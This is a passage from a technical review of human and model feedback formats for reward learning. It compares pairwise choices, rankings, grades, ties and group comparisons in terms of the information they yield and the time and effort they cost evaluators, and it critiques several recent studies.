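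With the softmax rule, training for 5,000 epochs raised the average over the eight tasks from 40 to 57 percent for independent pairs and from 46 to 75 percent for lists, according to an appendix. Lists reached 81 percent with the linear rule, so longer training removed much of that rule's original advantage.

With the softmax rule, independent pairs did better than lists after roughly similar amounts of training. Pairs reached 57 percent after 5,000 epochs (about 5,000 updates), and lists reached 46 percent after 300 epochs (about 3,500 updates). Lists did much better when both methods had 5,000 epochs, but by then the lists had received more than 50,000 updates. The experiments don't show whether independent pairs would have caught up or begun to overfit with that many updates.

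Choi and colleagues also varied the number of answers in each list, keeping the total number of answers at 500 and using the linear rule throughout. On the button task, success rose from 37 percent with independent pairs to 67 percent with lists of 100 answers and 78 percent with one list of 500. On the lever task, it rose from 70 percent to 96 and 99 percent. They attribute these gains to the extra information about preference strength in longer lists. But longer lists also produce more pairs, and therefore more updates per epoch, so this test has the same problem.

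Lists can still be useful in practice. Computer time is usually cheaper than human answers, so a designer may not care why a method works if it needs fewer answers. But if the benefit comes mainly from extra training, it would be simpler to keep independent pairs and train for longer.

### The test of a listwise loss

LiRE's standard version splits each list into pairs. An appendix compares this with a listwise loss computed over ten segments at a time. With 500 answers, splitting into pairs gave higher average success on five of the eight tasks, and the average across tasks was 75 percent, against 67 percent for the listwise loss. With 1,000 answers, pairs did better on six tasks, and the averages were 83 and 70 percent.

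With 500 answers, almost all of the difference came from the task with the button behind the wall, where splitting into pairs scored 79 percent and the listwise loss scored 18 percent. Without that task, both averages round to 74 percent. With 1,000 answers, splitting into pairs still led by about 6 points on the other seven tasks.

Choi and colleagues describe the listwise loss as based on the Plackett-Luce model, but it is not the likelihood of the ranking. The method assigns each group in the list a target score, with equal steps between groups, and trains the model to match only the probability that each segment is the best of the ten. For the walking clips, it would place C's target score as far from B's as from D's, although the true gaps are 0.2 and 1.8. Poor results with this loss are therefore weak evidence against the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, which does not assume equal steps.

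### One insider and one task

The only test of LiRE with human answers had a single evaluator, one of the paper's authors, who gave 200 answers with each method for a new dataset of the button task.

| Choice rule | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 38% | 41% | 78% |
| Linear | 43% | 74% | 91% |

LiRE's 40-point lead under the softmax rule is encouraging because the two methods differ only in how they collect and expand the answers. It at least shows that a real person can answer consistently enough for LiRE to work.

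But an author knows how the task works and which method should win, and nothing in the paper indicates that this author was blinded to the method in use. Averaging over several training runs cannot correct for this, because every run used the same person's answers. Pressing a button is also a simple goal, and progress toward it is easy to see, so the evaluator had little reason to give inconsistent preferences. We can learn almost nothing from the test about how other people would answer, or about tasks in which they must weigh speed against safety.

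Evidence from other studies is also limited. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an interface for comparing groups of clips produced better policies in seven of ten expert sessions, which is too few to establish a difference.

### What a list costs

For the same number of questions, a ranked list covers fewer clips than independent pairs do. Five hundred independent questions can involve up to 1,000 clips, whereas SeqRank used about 501 and LiRE about 237. If good and bad behavior can take many forms, covering more of them may be more useful than knowing exactly how a few compare. Building several short lists instead of one long one is a compromise, because placing each clip takes fewer comparisons.

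The evaluator must also answer the questions in order, because the program uses each answer to choose the next question. A hundred people could judge a hundred independent pairs at the same time, but they could not build one list much faster than a single person could, a limitation Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Several people could still build separate lists in parallel, which would also keep one person's standards from affecting another's list.

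Finally, the program assumes that preferences are transitive. Someone who weighs speed, steadiness and safety differently in each comparison might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No list can represent those answers, and the list the program builds would depend on the order in which the clips arrived. A reward model with a single return per clip can't represent them either, but with independent pairs the program doesn't add labels that the person might reject.

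Even a perfectly consistent evaluator can violate the assumption that ties are transitive. If an evaluator calls any gap below 1.1 a tie, and the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both below 1.1 but the gap between A and C is 1.2, the evaluator will call the first two pairs ties but prefer A to C. LiRE's simulated evaluator used such a threshold, so a group of tied segments in LiRE's lists could include segments that the evaluator would have ranked if asked. A larger threshold reduced LiRE's success, and on the button task a threshold of 25 removed most of its advantage over independent pairs.

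When the researchers reversed up to 30 percent of the simulated answers at random, LiRE's performance fell less than that of independent pairs with the same linear rule. On the lever task, LiRE did better with 30 percent wrong answers than independent pairs did with none. The mistakes were as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones, which is a harsher assumption than the Bradley-Terry model makes. Comparing a clip with many others evidently offsets some of the harm from a wrong answer.

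### When a vision-language model does the ranking

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human evaluator. It does not get tired, and it can rank five images in one request, just as it can compare two. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested whether rankings from such a model train better agents than its pairwise choices do. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the evaluator and gave it single still images instead of clips.

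The agents learned three Meta-World tasks over 100,000 steps, with five runs for each method. After a warm-up phase, the program sent the evaluator four groups of randomly chosen images in each of 182 rounds. In the ranking conditions, each group contained three, four or five images. The researchers trained the reward model either on the full Plackett-Luce likelihood or on all the pairs in each ranking. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method that asks a vision-language model to describe two images and then choose between them.

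| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one request each | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
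| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

Policies trained in the six ranking conditions succeeded in an average of 53 percent of attempts, compared with 55 percent for those trained on ordinary pairs. Each ranking would have carried nearly four times as much information as a pair if the evaluator had ranked four images as consistently as it compared two, but the policies' success rates showed no such advantage.

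The paper emphasizes that on each task at least one ranking size was competitive with or better than the other methods. But choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favors rankings. On the door task, the standard errors for the Plackett-Luce conditions were 13 to 19 points. With errors that large, the highest-scoring of three equally good methods would typically land about 14 points above their true average by luck.

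The results also don't settle which loss is better for rankings. The clearest difference was on the button task with five images, where Plackett-Luce scored 26 percent and splitting the rankings into pairs scored 7 percent. The p-value was 0.045, but it rose to 0.41 after correction for the nine comparisons the researchers made. Five runs could easily miss a real difference, so the experiment doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

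Rankings could not help much on the drawer task, where ordinary pairs already did about as well as the true reward. On the other two tasks, the instructions may have hurt results by requiring the evaluator to give a complete order even if the differences were subtle. Randomly chosen images may be nearly identical, so a forced ranking of them could contain several guesses.

The choice of images seemed to matter more than the number. In a smaller test on the drawer task, the program requested only one ranking of three images per round. Over three runs, success was 27 percent with randomly chosen images and 93 percent with images from different stages of the task. The researchers didn't test pairs chosen the same way, so the gain may have little to do with ranking.

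In five runs with random images, policies trained on one ranking of three per round with the Plackett-Luce loss succeeded 49 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for policies trained on four pairs per round. The rankings used a quarter as many requests. The Fisher calculation would predict a drop in success, because a ranking of three is only as informative as 2.33 comparisons.

The experiment is also a poor guide to human evaluators. A still image shows how far open a drawer is, but not whether the robot opened it smoothly. The researchers had to try several camera positions and chose tasks in which progress was easy to see. Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test.

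### Other ways to obtain a ranking

People can also rate each clip separately, and a program can order the clips by rating. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested this kind of method with eight participants. Agents trained on the learned rewards did nearly as well as agents trained on rewards from simulated ratings, although participants often rated trajectories with similar true returns differently. Each clip needs only one judgment, but the ranking is reliable only if the person's standards stay the same throughout.

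In *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), a robot navigation method, people answer five yes-or-no questions about a scene, such as whether the robot can turn left. A formula then ranks many possible actions by their distance from a reference action, adjusted for the answers. The Plackett-Luce loss treats this as an ordinary ranking, but most of the ranking's detail comes from the formula, not from people's answers.

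Some recent work on language-model agents ranks trajectories with tournaments. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a language model compares trajectories in pairs, judging each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favor one position. The paper tests five tournament designs, which trade off the number of comparisons against the accuracy of the ranking. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses a single-elimination tournament and converts the final ranks into equally spaced rewards, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst.

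For the walking clips, these rewards would be 1 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.33 for C and 0 for D. The small difference between B and C would count as much as the large one between C and D. And if all four trajectories failed, the best would still receive a reward of 1.

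## Do richer answers save the evaluator time and effort?

A ranking of four clips carries more information than a pairwise answer, but it also takes longer to give. Experiments that count only answers hide this difference. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares ratings of single clips with the same number of pairwise choices, and points out that the pairwise choices require a person to assess twice as many clips. Whether a ranking saves effort depends on how the effort is split between watching clips and deciding between them.

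### Clips watched and comparisons made

An evaluator watches two clips to give one pairwise answer, so each clip yields half a pairwise answer's worth of information. Choosing the best of four clips is worth 1.5 pairwise answers, or 0.375 per clip, which is 0.75 times the pairwise rate. Ranking four clips is worth 3.83, or 0.96 per clip, which is 1.92 times the pairwise rate. If watching clips took up all the evaluator's time, rankings would nearly halve the work needed for the same amount of information, and best-of-four choices would increase it by a third.

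Deciding also takes effort. Suppose the evaluator sorts four clips mentally by binary search, as LiRE does with its questions. Ordering the first two clips takes one comparison. Placing the third takes one comparison in a third of cases and two in the rest, or 1.67 on average, and placing the fourth always takes two. The average total is 4.67, so the ranking yields 3.83/4.67 = 0.82 pairwise answers per mental comparison. Picking the best of four takes three comparisons and yields only 0.5 pairwise answers per comparison.

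The ranking yields less than 1 because its comparisons reuse the same impression of each clip, whereas separate questions allow a fresh look.

Some researchers who collect judgments of text ask for the best and the worst of four items. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) explains that this settles five of the six pairs, leaving out only the order of the middle two. For four equally good clips, the slopes of the Plackett-Luce loss for a full ranking have sizes 0.75, 0.42, 0.08 and 1.08, from first place to last. The ranking's total information is the sum of their squares, 1.92. Without the order of the middle two clips, both of their slopes have size 0.17, and the sum falls only to 1.79. A pairwise answer carries ½, so a best-and-worst answer carries as much information as 3.58 pairwise answers. An evaluator can find the best and worst in four comparisons by comparing two pairs,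 then the two winners, then the two losers.

| Answer | Value in pairwise answers | Value per clip (pair = 1) | Mental comparisons | Value per mental comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Best of four | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Best and worst of four | 3.58 | 1.79 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Ranking of four | 3.83 | 1.92 | 4.67 | 0.82 |
| Ranking of eight | 10.56 | 2.64 | 15.6 | 0.68 |

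These figures are idealised. They depend on the assumptions behind the information values, and they hold only if the evaluator watches each clip just once and remembers it perfectly.

The advantage also shrinks if the evaluator chooses less consistently than on pairs. Information is proportional to β², where β is the evaluator's consistency and equals 1 on pairs. A ranking of four therefore gives more information per clip than pairs only while 1.92·β² > 1, which means β must be above 0.72. For a ranking of eight, the threshold is 0.62. A best-of-four choice gives less information per clip than pairs at equal consistency, and the evaluator would have to be 15 percent more consistent than on pairs to make up the difference.

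Simulations can't show how far β falls. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback with one common scheme for adding noise, and it calls for studies with people to find the right values for each kind. Such studies are uncommon. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

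### Seconds to watch and seconds to decide

To combine the two costs, let w be the seconds it takes to watch a clip and c the seconds each mental comparison takes. The answers then take

pair: 2w + c

best of four: 4w + 3c

best and worst of four: 4w + 4c

ranking of four: 4w + 4.67c

A ranking saves time if it takes less than 3.83 pairs would:

4w + 4.67c < 3.83·(2w + c)

This simplifies to c < 4.4w. A best-of-four choice never saves time, because 4w + 3c is always more than 1.5·(2w + c).

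For short clips, with w = 1.5 and c = 1, a pair takes 4 seconds, in line with the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed. A ranking takes 10.7 seconds and replaces 15.3 seconds of pairwise answers, a saving of 30 percent. With 30-second clips and 5 seconds per comparison, a ranking takes 143 seconds and replaces 249, a saving of 42 percent. The break-even β is 0.83 for the short clips and 0.76 for the long ones.

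Replaying clips can cancel the time saved by ranking. In both examples, ranking still saves time if the evaluator replays three clips, but not if they replay four. If they replayed both clips for every mental comparison, ranking would yield the equivalent of only 0.82 pairwise answers in the time it takes to give one.

The model also assumes that people watch one clip at a time, but many interfaces play two videos side by side. If an evaluator can follow two clips at once but must watch four one at a time, a pair takes w + c and a ranking still takes 4w + 4.67c. The 3.83 pairs then take 3.83w + 3.83c, so pairs are always faster. If the evaluator can watch the four clips as two side-by-side pairs, one pair after the other, rankings save time again when c is below 2.2w.

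Grading doesn't require the evaluator to watch extra clips. On a close pair, an answer chosen from four equally likely grades carries as much information as 1.25 binary answers, so grading saves time if choosing the grade adds less than a quarter to the time the pair takes. That limit is 1 second for the short clips and 16 seconds for the long ones. On a pair with a reward gap of 2, the graded answer carries 2.6 times as much information as a binary one, so the limits rise to about 6 and 104 seconds. A tie button may save time directly, since close pairs tend to take longest and the button lets the evaluator stop looking for a difference.

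### How long people actually take

Nobody seems to have timed the same people on pairs, best-of-K choices and rankings of the same robot clips. The nearest measurements come from text. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a program to separate positive words from negative ones. They fitted response times from a crowdsourced study for three kinds of question: labeling one word, picking the most positive or most negative word from a list and labeling it, and ranking a list and marking where the positive words end. They then simulated annotators based on human data to find how many answers the program needed to reach 75 percent accuracy.

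Multiplying the two numbers gives the total time. The last column of the table adds five seconds for every item shown, as if each word were a short clip, and assumes that the program needs the same number of answers.

| Answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes, words | Total minutes with 5 extra seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 | 205 |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 | 468 | 51 | 207 |
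| Rank four and label | 17.3 | 191 | 55 | 119 |

When the items are words, picking and ranking take about the same total time, although ranking needs far fewer answers. These results transfer poorly to clips, because each additional word adds only 0.63 seconds to a pick, while a clip adds at least its own length. At five seconds per item, picking is no faster than simple labeling, and ranking takes a little over half as long as either. People can also glance back at a word but have to remember or replay a clip, which would make ranking slower than the last column shows. The baseline here is a label on one item, not a comparison of two.

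Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also let the program choose the question with the most expected bits per second, which cut the total time by more than 57 percent compared with labels alone. Bıyık's rule subtracts a penalty from the information, so someone must decide how much information a minute is worth. Choosing by bits per second avoids that decision but doesn't indicate when to stop asking questions. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues likewise let the designer set penalties that steer a robot's choice between types of question.

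The best timing data for robot videos cover only pairwise comparisons. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had 21 people each compare 115 pairs of clips in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. Participants took 1,350 seconds on average, or 11.7 seconds a pair. The clips lasted up to 8 seconds and played side by side.

Suppose every clip lasted 8 seconds and people watched both clips in a pair at once, which leaves 3.7 seconds for the decision. Ranking four clips would then take 49 seconds if they watched them one at a time and 33 seconds if they watched them two at a time. The pairwise answers that the ranking replaces would take 45 seconds. So even with measured times, whether ranking saves time depends on how many clips a person can follow at once.

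Times are longer when people design a robot's behavior interactively. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants spent 27 seconds on average answering a query about a robot's signals, and 9 seconds on each behavior they chose to try out. These are different activities, so the difference in time doesn't mean that one teaches the robot faster.

Two studies compared pairwise choices with ratings, which record more than a winner. For videos of computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found that pairwise choices were about 6 seconds faster per page and more reliable across people, with a coefficient of 0.77 compared with 0.62. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time among eight participants, who spent much of the roughly 10 seconds per answer reading. If evaluators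 spend most of their time taking in the material, as they would with long clips, the answer format adds little to the total time.

### Tired evaluators and overlooked collisions

Before building their interface, Lyu and colleagues asked 12 people to use a plain pairwise interface to compare 36 pairs of robot clips, then interviewed them. The task took 6 to 22 minutes. Several participants were bored or mentally exhausted by the end, and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

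One participant did not notice the can bumping against the table, and others said they couldn't judge contact force or power use from a video. Some changed their criteria during the task. One first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure, then saw that the robot could still pick it up and gave collisions a different priority.

The choice models treat errors as random noise that averages out over many answers. But if most people miss a collision, that error doesn't average out, and if someone changes their criterion partway through, their early answers contradict later ones. Rankings could help people keep their criteria consistent, because seeing several clips together shows the range of behavior. But rankings leave people less attention for each clip, so they would probably overlook more details.

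The finished interface marks collisions and other key moments in each clip, shows unusual features, starts with varied pairs and suggests a break after an inconsistent answer. Another 21 people used it on 115 pairs. When ten pairs were repeated, they gave the same answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the group with the plain interface. They took longer than that group, 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350, but the two groups' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly.

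If every pair had the same reward gap and people judged each repeat afresh, agreement of 79 percent would imply that they chose the better clip 88 percent of the time, and agreement of 89 percent would imply 94 percent. This corresponds to a 39 percent increase in β. On close pairs, each answer would then give nearly twice as much information but take 39 percent more time. The gain would be much smaller on clear-cut pairs. These estimates are only rough, because the two groups saw different sequences of pairs and some people may have remembered their earlier answers. But improving the pairwise interface may help as much as changing the answer format.

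Telling people what to focus on has a similar effect. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 participants taught a robot through ten preference questions per task, and the learned reward was better when the program explained for which feature its estimate was uncertain. Some participants found this easier, but others didn't know how to weigh the feature against everything else, which is a risk if their answers should reflect the whole clip.

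Memory limits how many clips an evaluator can rank at once. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) asked people to rank only three robot trajectories at a time for this reason, and after a pilot study still had to add a box for looking back at earlier ones. The calculations above assume that evaluators can sort the clips mentally without looking back.

Answering many small questions is also tiring. In one condition of *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants compared every pair of settings, 153 pairs in total. The researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Finishing in that time would have meant answering about every 12 seconds. A sorting procedure would have needed fewer answers.

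Time alone can miss part of the effort. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) also had 144 participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking more attention. After each type of question, participants rated their mental effort. Half of them judged videos of a simulated lunar lander.

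Marking the best part of a video was the most demanding task. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the least demanding, and choosing between two videos fell in between. Asking whether the preferred clip is acceptable may therefore add little effort to a comparison. The study did not include rankings. However, Koppol and colleagues expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers, and four clips can be ranked in 24 different orders.

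### Do people agree about ties?

A tie takes almost no effort to record, but people seem to disagree about when to use one. In *MSBench* (2026), a test of video generators, annotators compared the same 30 pairs of videos and could call a tie. Their answers matched 63.3 percent of the time overall, and 77.0 percent of the time when neither of two annotators had called a tie.

Both percentages are consistent with three annotators per pair and 57 matching answers, out of 90 in total or 74 when ties are excluded. If that is right, no two annotators agreed on a tie. This may be chance, since there would have been only about eight ties, but it suggests that a tie often depends more on the individual annotator's threshold for calling one than on the videos.

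In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality, and the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent across annotators. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper concludes that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But if the consensus consists mostly of strict preferences, anyone who often sees no difference will disagree with it, whether or not they are careless. Repeating some pairs for the same annotator would distinguish carelessness from consistently seeing no difference.

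### One verdict on two groups of clips

An evaluator can also judge many clips at once by comparing groups. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues describe an interface that arranges clips in a circular chart, with similar behavior in the same branch. The evaluator clicks on two branches, watches the clips in both groups, removes or moves any that don't fit, and chooses the group closer to the desired behavior. The program also suggests groups that its reward models disagree about.

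When the evaluator compares a group of m clips with a group of n clips, the program draws as many training pairs as the larger group has clips. An earlier method used all m × n pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the policies often got stuck at mediocre behavior.

They first tested the interface with simulated evaluators on six control tasks, with five runs per method. They report that it increased policy returns over pairwise comparison by 69.34 percent when the evaluator found groups by exploring and by 41.3 percent when the program chose the groups. These figures seem to be differences on a rescaled score, in which the middle half of the results spans one unit, and not ratios of returns. The reported difference between the two methods, 28.04, is 69.34 − 41.3. In the original units, the gain from exploring ranged from about 1 percent on two tasks to more than sixfold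 on a walking task where pairwise training had almost failed.

The simulated explorer also had an unrealistic advantage, because it chose groups by their true average returns. It supplied 690 preferences on average, compared with 400 from pairwise comparison. With the number of preferences fixed, its lead over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant, and the groups chosen by the program did significantly worse than pairwise comparison.

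Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then used both interfaces to train a simulated hopping robot, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7 percent more preferences with the groupwise interface. The task's true reward contradicted 10.8 percent of the groupwise preferences and 12.8 percent of the pairwise ones. The final policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers do not claim statistical significance with so few people.

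A verdict on two groups of five produces five training pairs, but it is still one answer with two possible values, so the extra preferences don't imply 86.7 percent more information. The verdict can be more informative than an ordinary comparison because the evaluator averages over several clips. If evaluators' errors on different clips are independent and they weigh every clip equally, a close verdict on two groups of five could be as informative as five separate comparisons. In practice, people tend to make the same mistake on similar clips, and they may watch only one or two from each group.

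Mixed groups can also produce false labels. Suppose one group contains A, the striding robot, and D, the toppling one, while the other contains B and C, which both shuffle. The first group's average return is 0.5 and the second's is 0.9, so the evaluator should prefer the shufflers. If the program then pairs B with A, it records that shuffling beats striding. Removing outliers from the groups prevents this, but it takes time and attention.

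When error rates are based on a true reward, some "errors" may be real preferences. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) could see the return of each clip, yet in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This problem is smaller in the groupwise study, because the researchers told participants to look first at how far the robot moved to the right and then at its height.

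Participants rated the groupwise interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that it increases cognitive load. The interface also required training, and they recommend it for focused, well-trained users and fewer than 200 clips per round.

### When the evaluator is a scarce expert

Richer answers are most attractive when the evaluator's time is expensive and the clips are long. Suppose an expert has two hours to watch two-minute clips, one at a time. A mental comparison takes 15 seconds, and a grade adds 10 seconds to a pairwise answer.

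| Format | Answers in two hours | Value in pairwise answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 28 | 28 |
| Pairs with four grades | 27 | 34 |
| Best of four | 13 | 20 |
| Best and worst of four | 13 | 47 |
| Ranking of four | 13 | 50 |

The ranking keeps its lead over independent pairs only if the expert's β is at least 0.75 after eight minutes of video. Whether an expert can reach that level depends on the task. It is probably easier to remember which of four robots fell over than which moved most smoothly.

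Pairs can also save viewing time. In the sequential comparisons of Hwang and colleagues, the expert compares each new clip with the one before it, so after the first question they watch only one clip per answer. They can give 52 answers in two hours and have to remember one earlier clip instead of three. These answers are worth slightly less than independent ones because consecutive answers depend on the expert's impression of the same clip. For three equally good clips, the two linked answers are worth 1.92 independent answers. Even so, sequential pairs provide nearly all of the ranking's advantage.

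Grades also work well with a single expert. One grade indicates how much better one trajectory is than the other, whereas a designer can't ask the same expert a binary question a hundred times to find out. The designer also has to estimate only one person's thresholds.

That advantage disappears if the designer pools several experts without calibrating each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of extreme scores (1 or 5 on a five-point scale) ranged from 10 to 81 percent across annotators. The annotators agreed more closely on pairwise choices, so these may work better than scores when each expert can give only a few answers.
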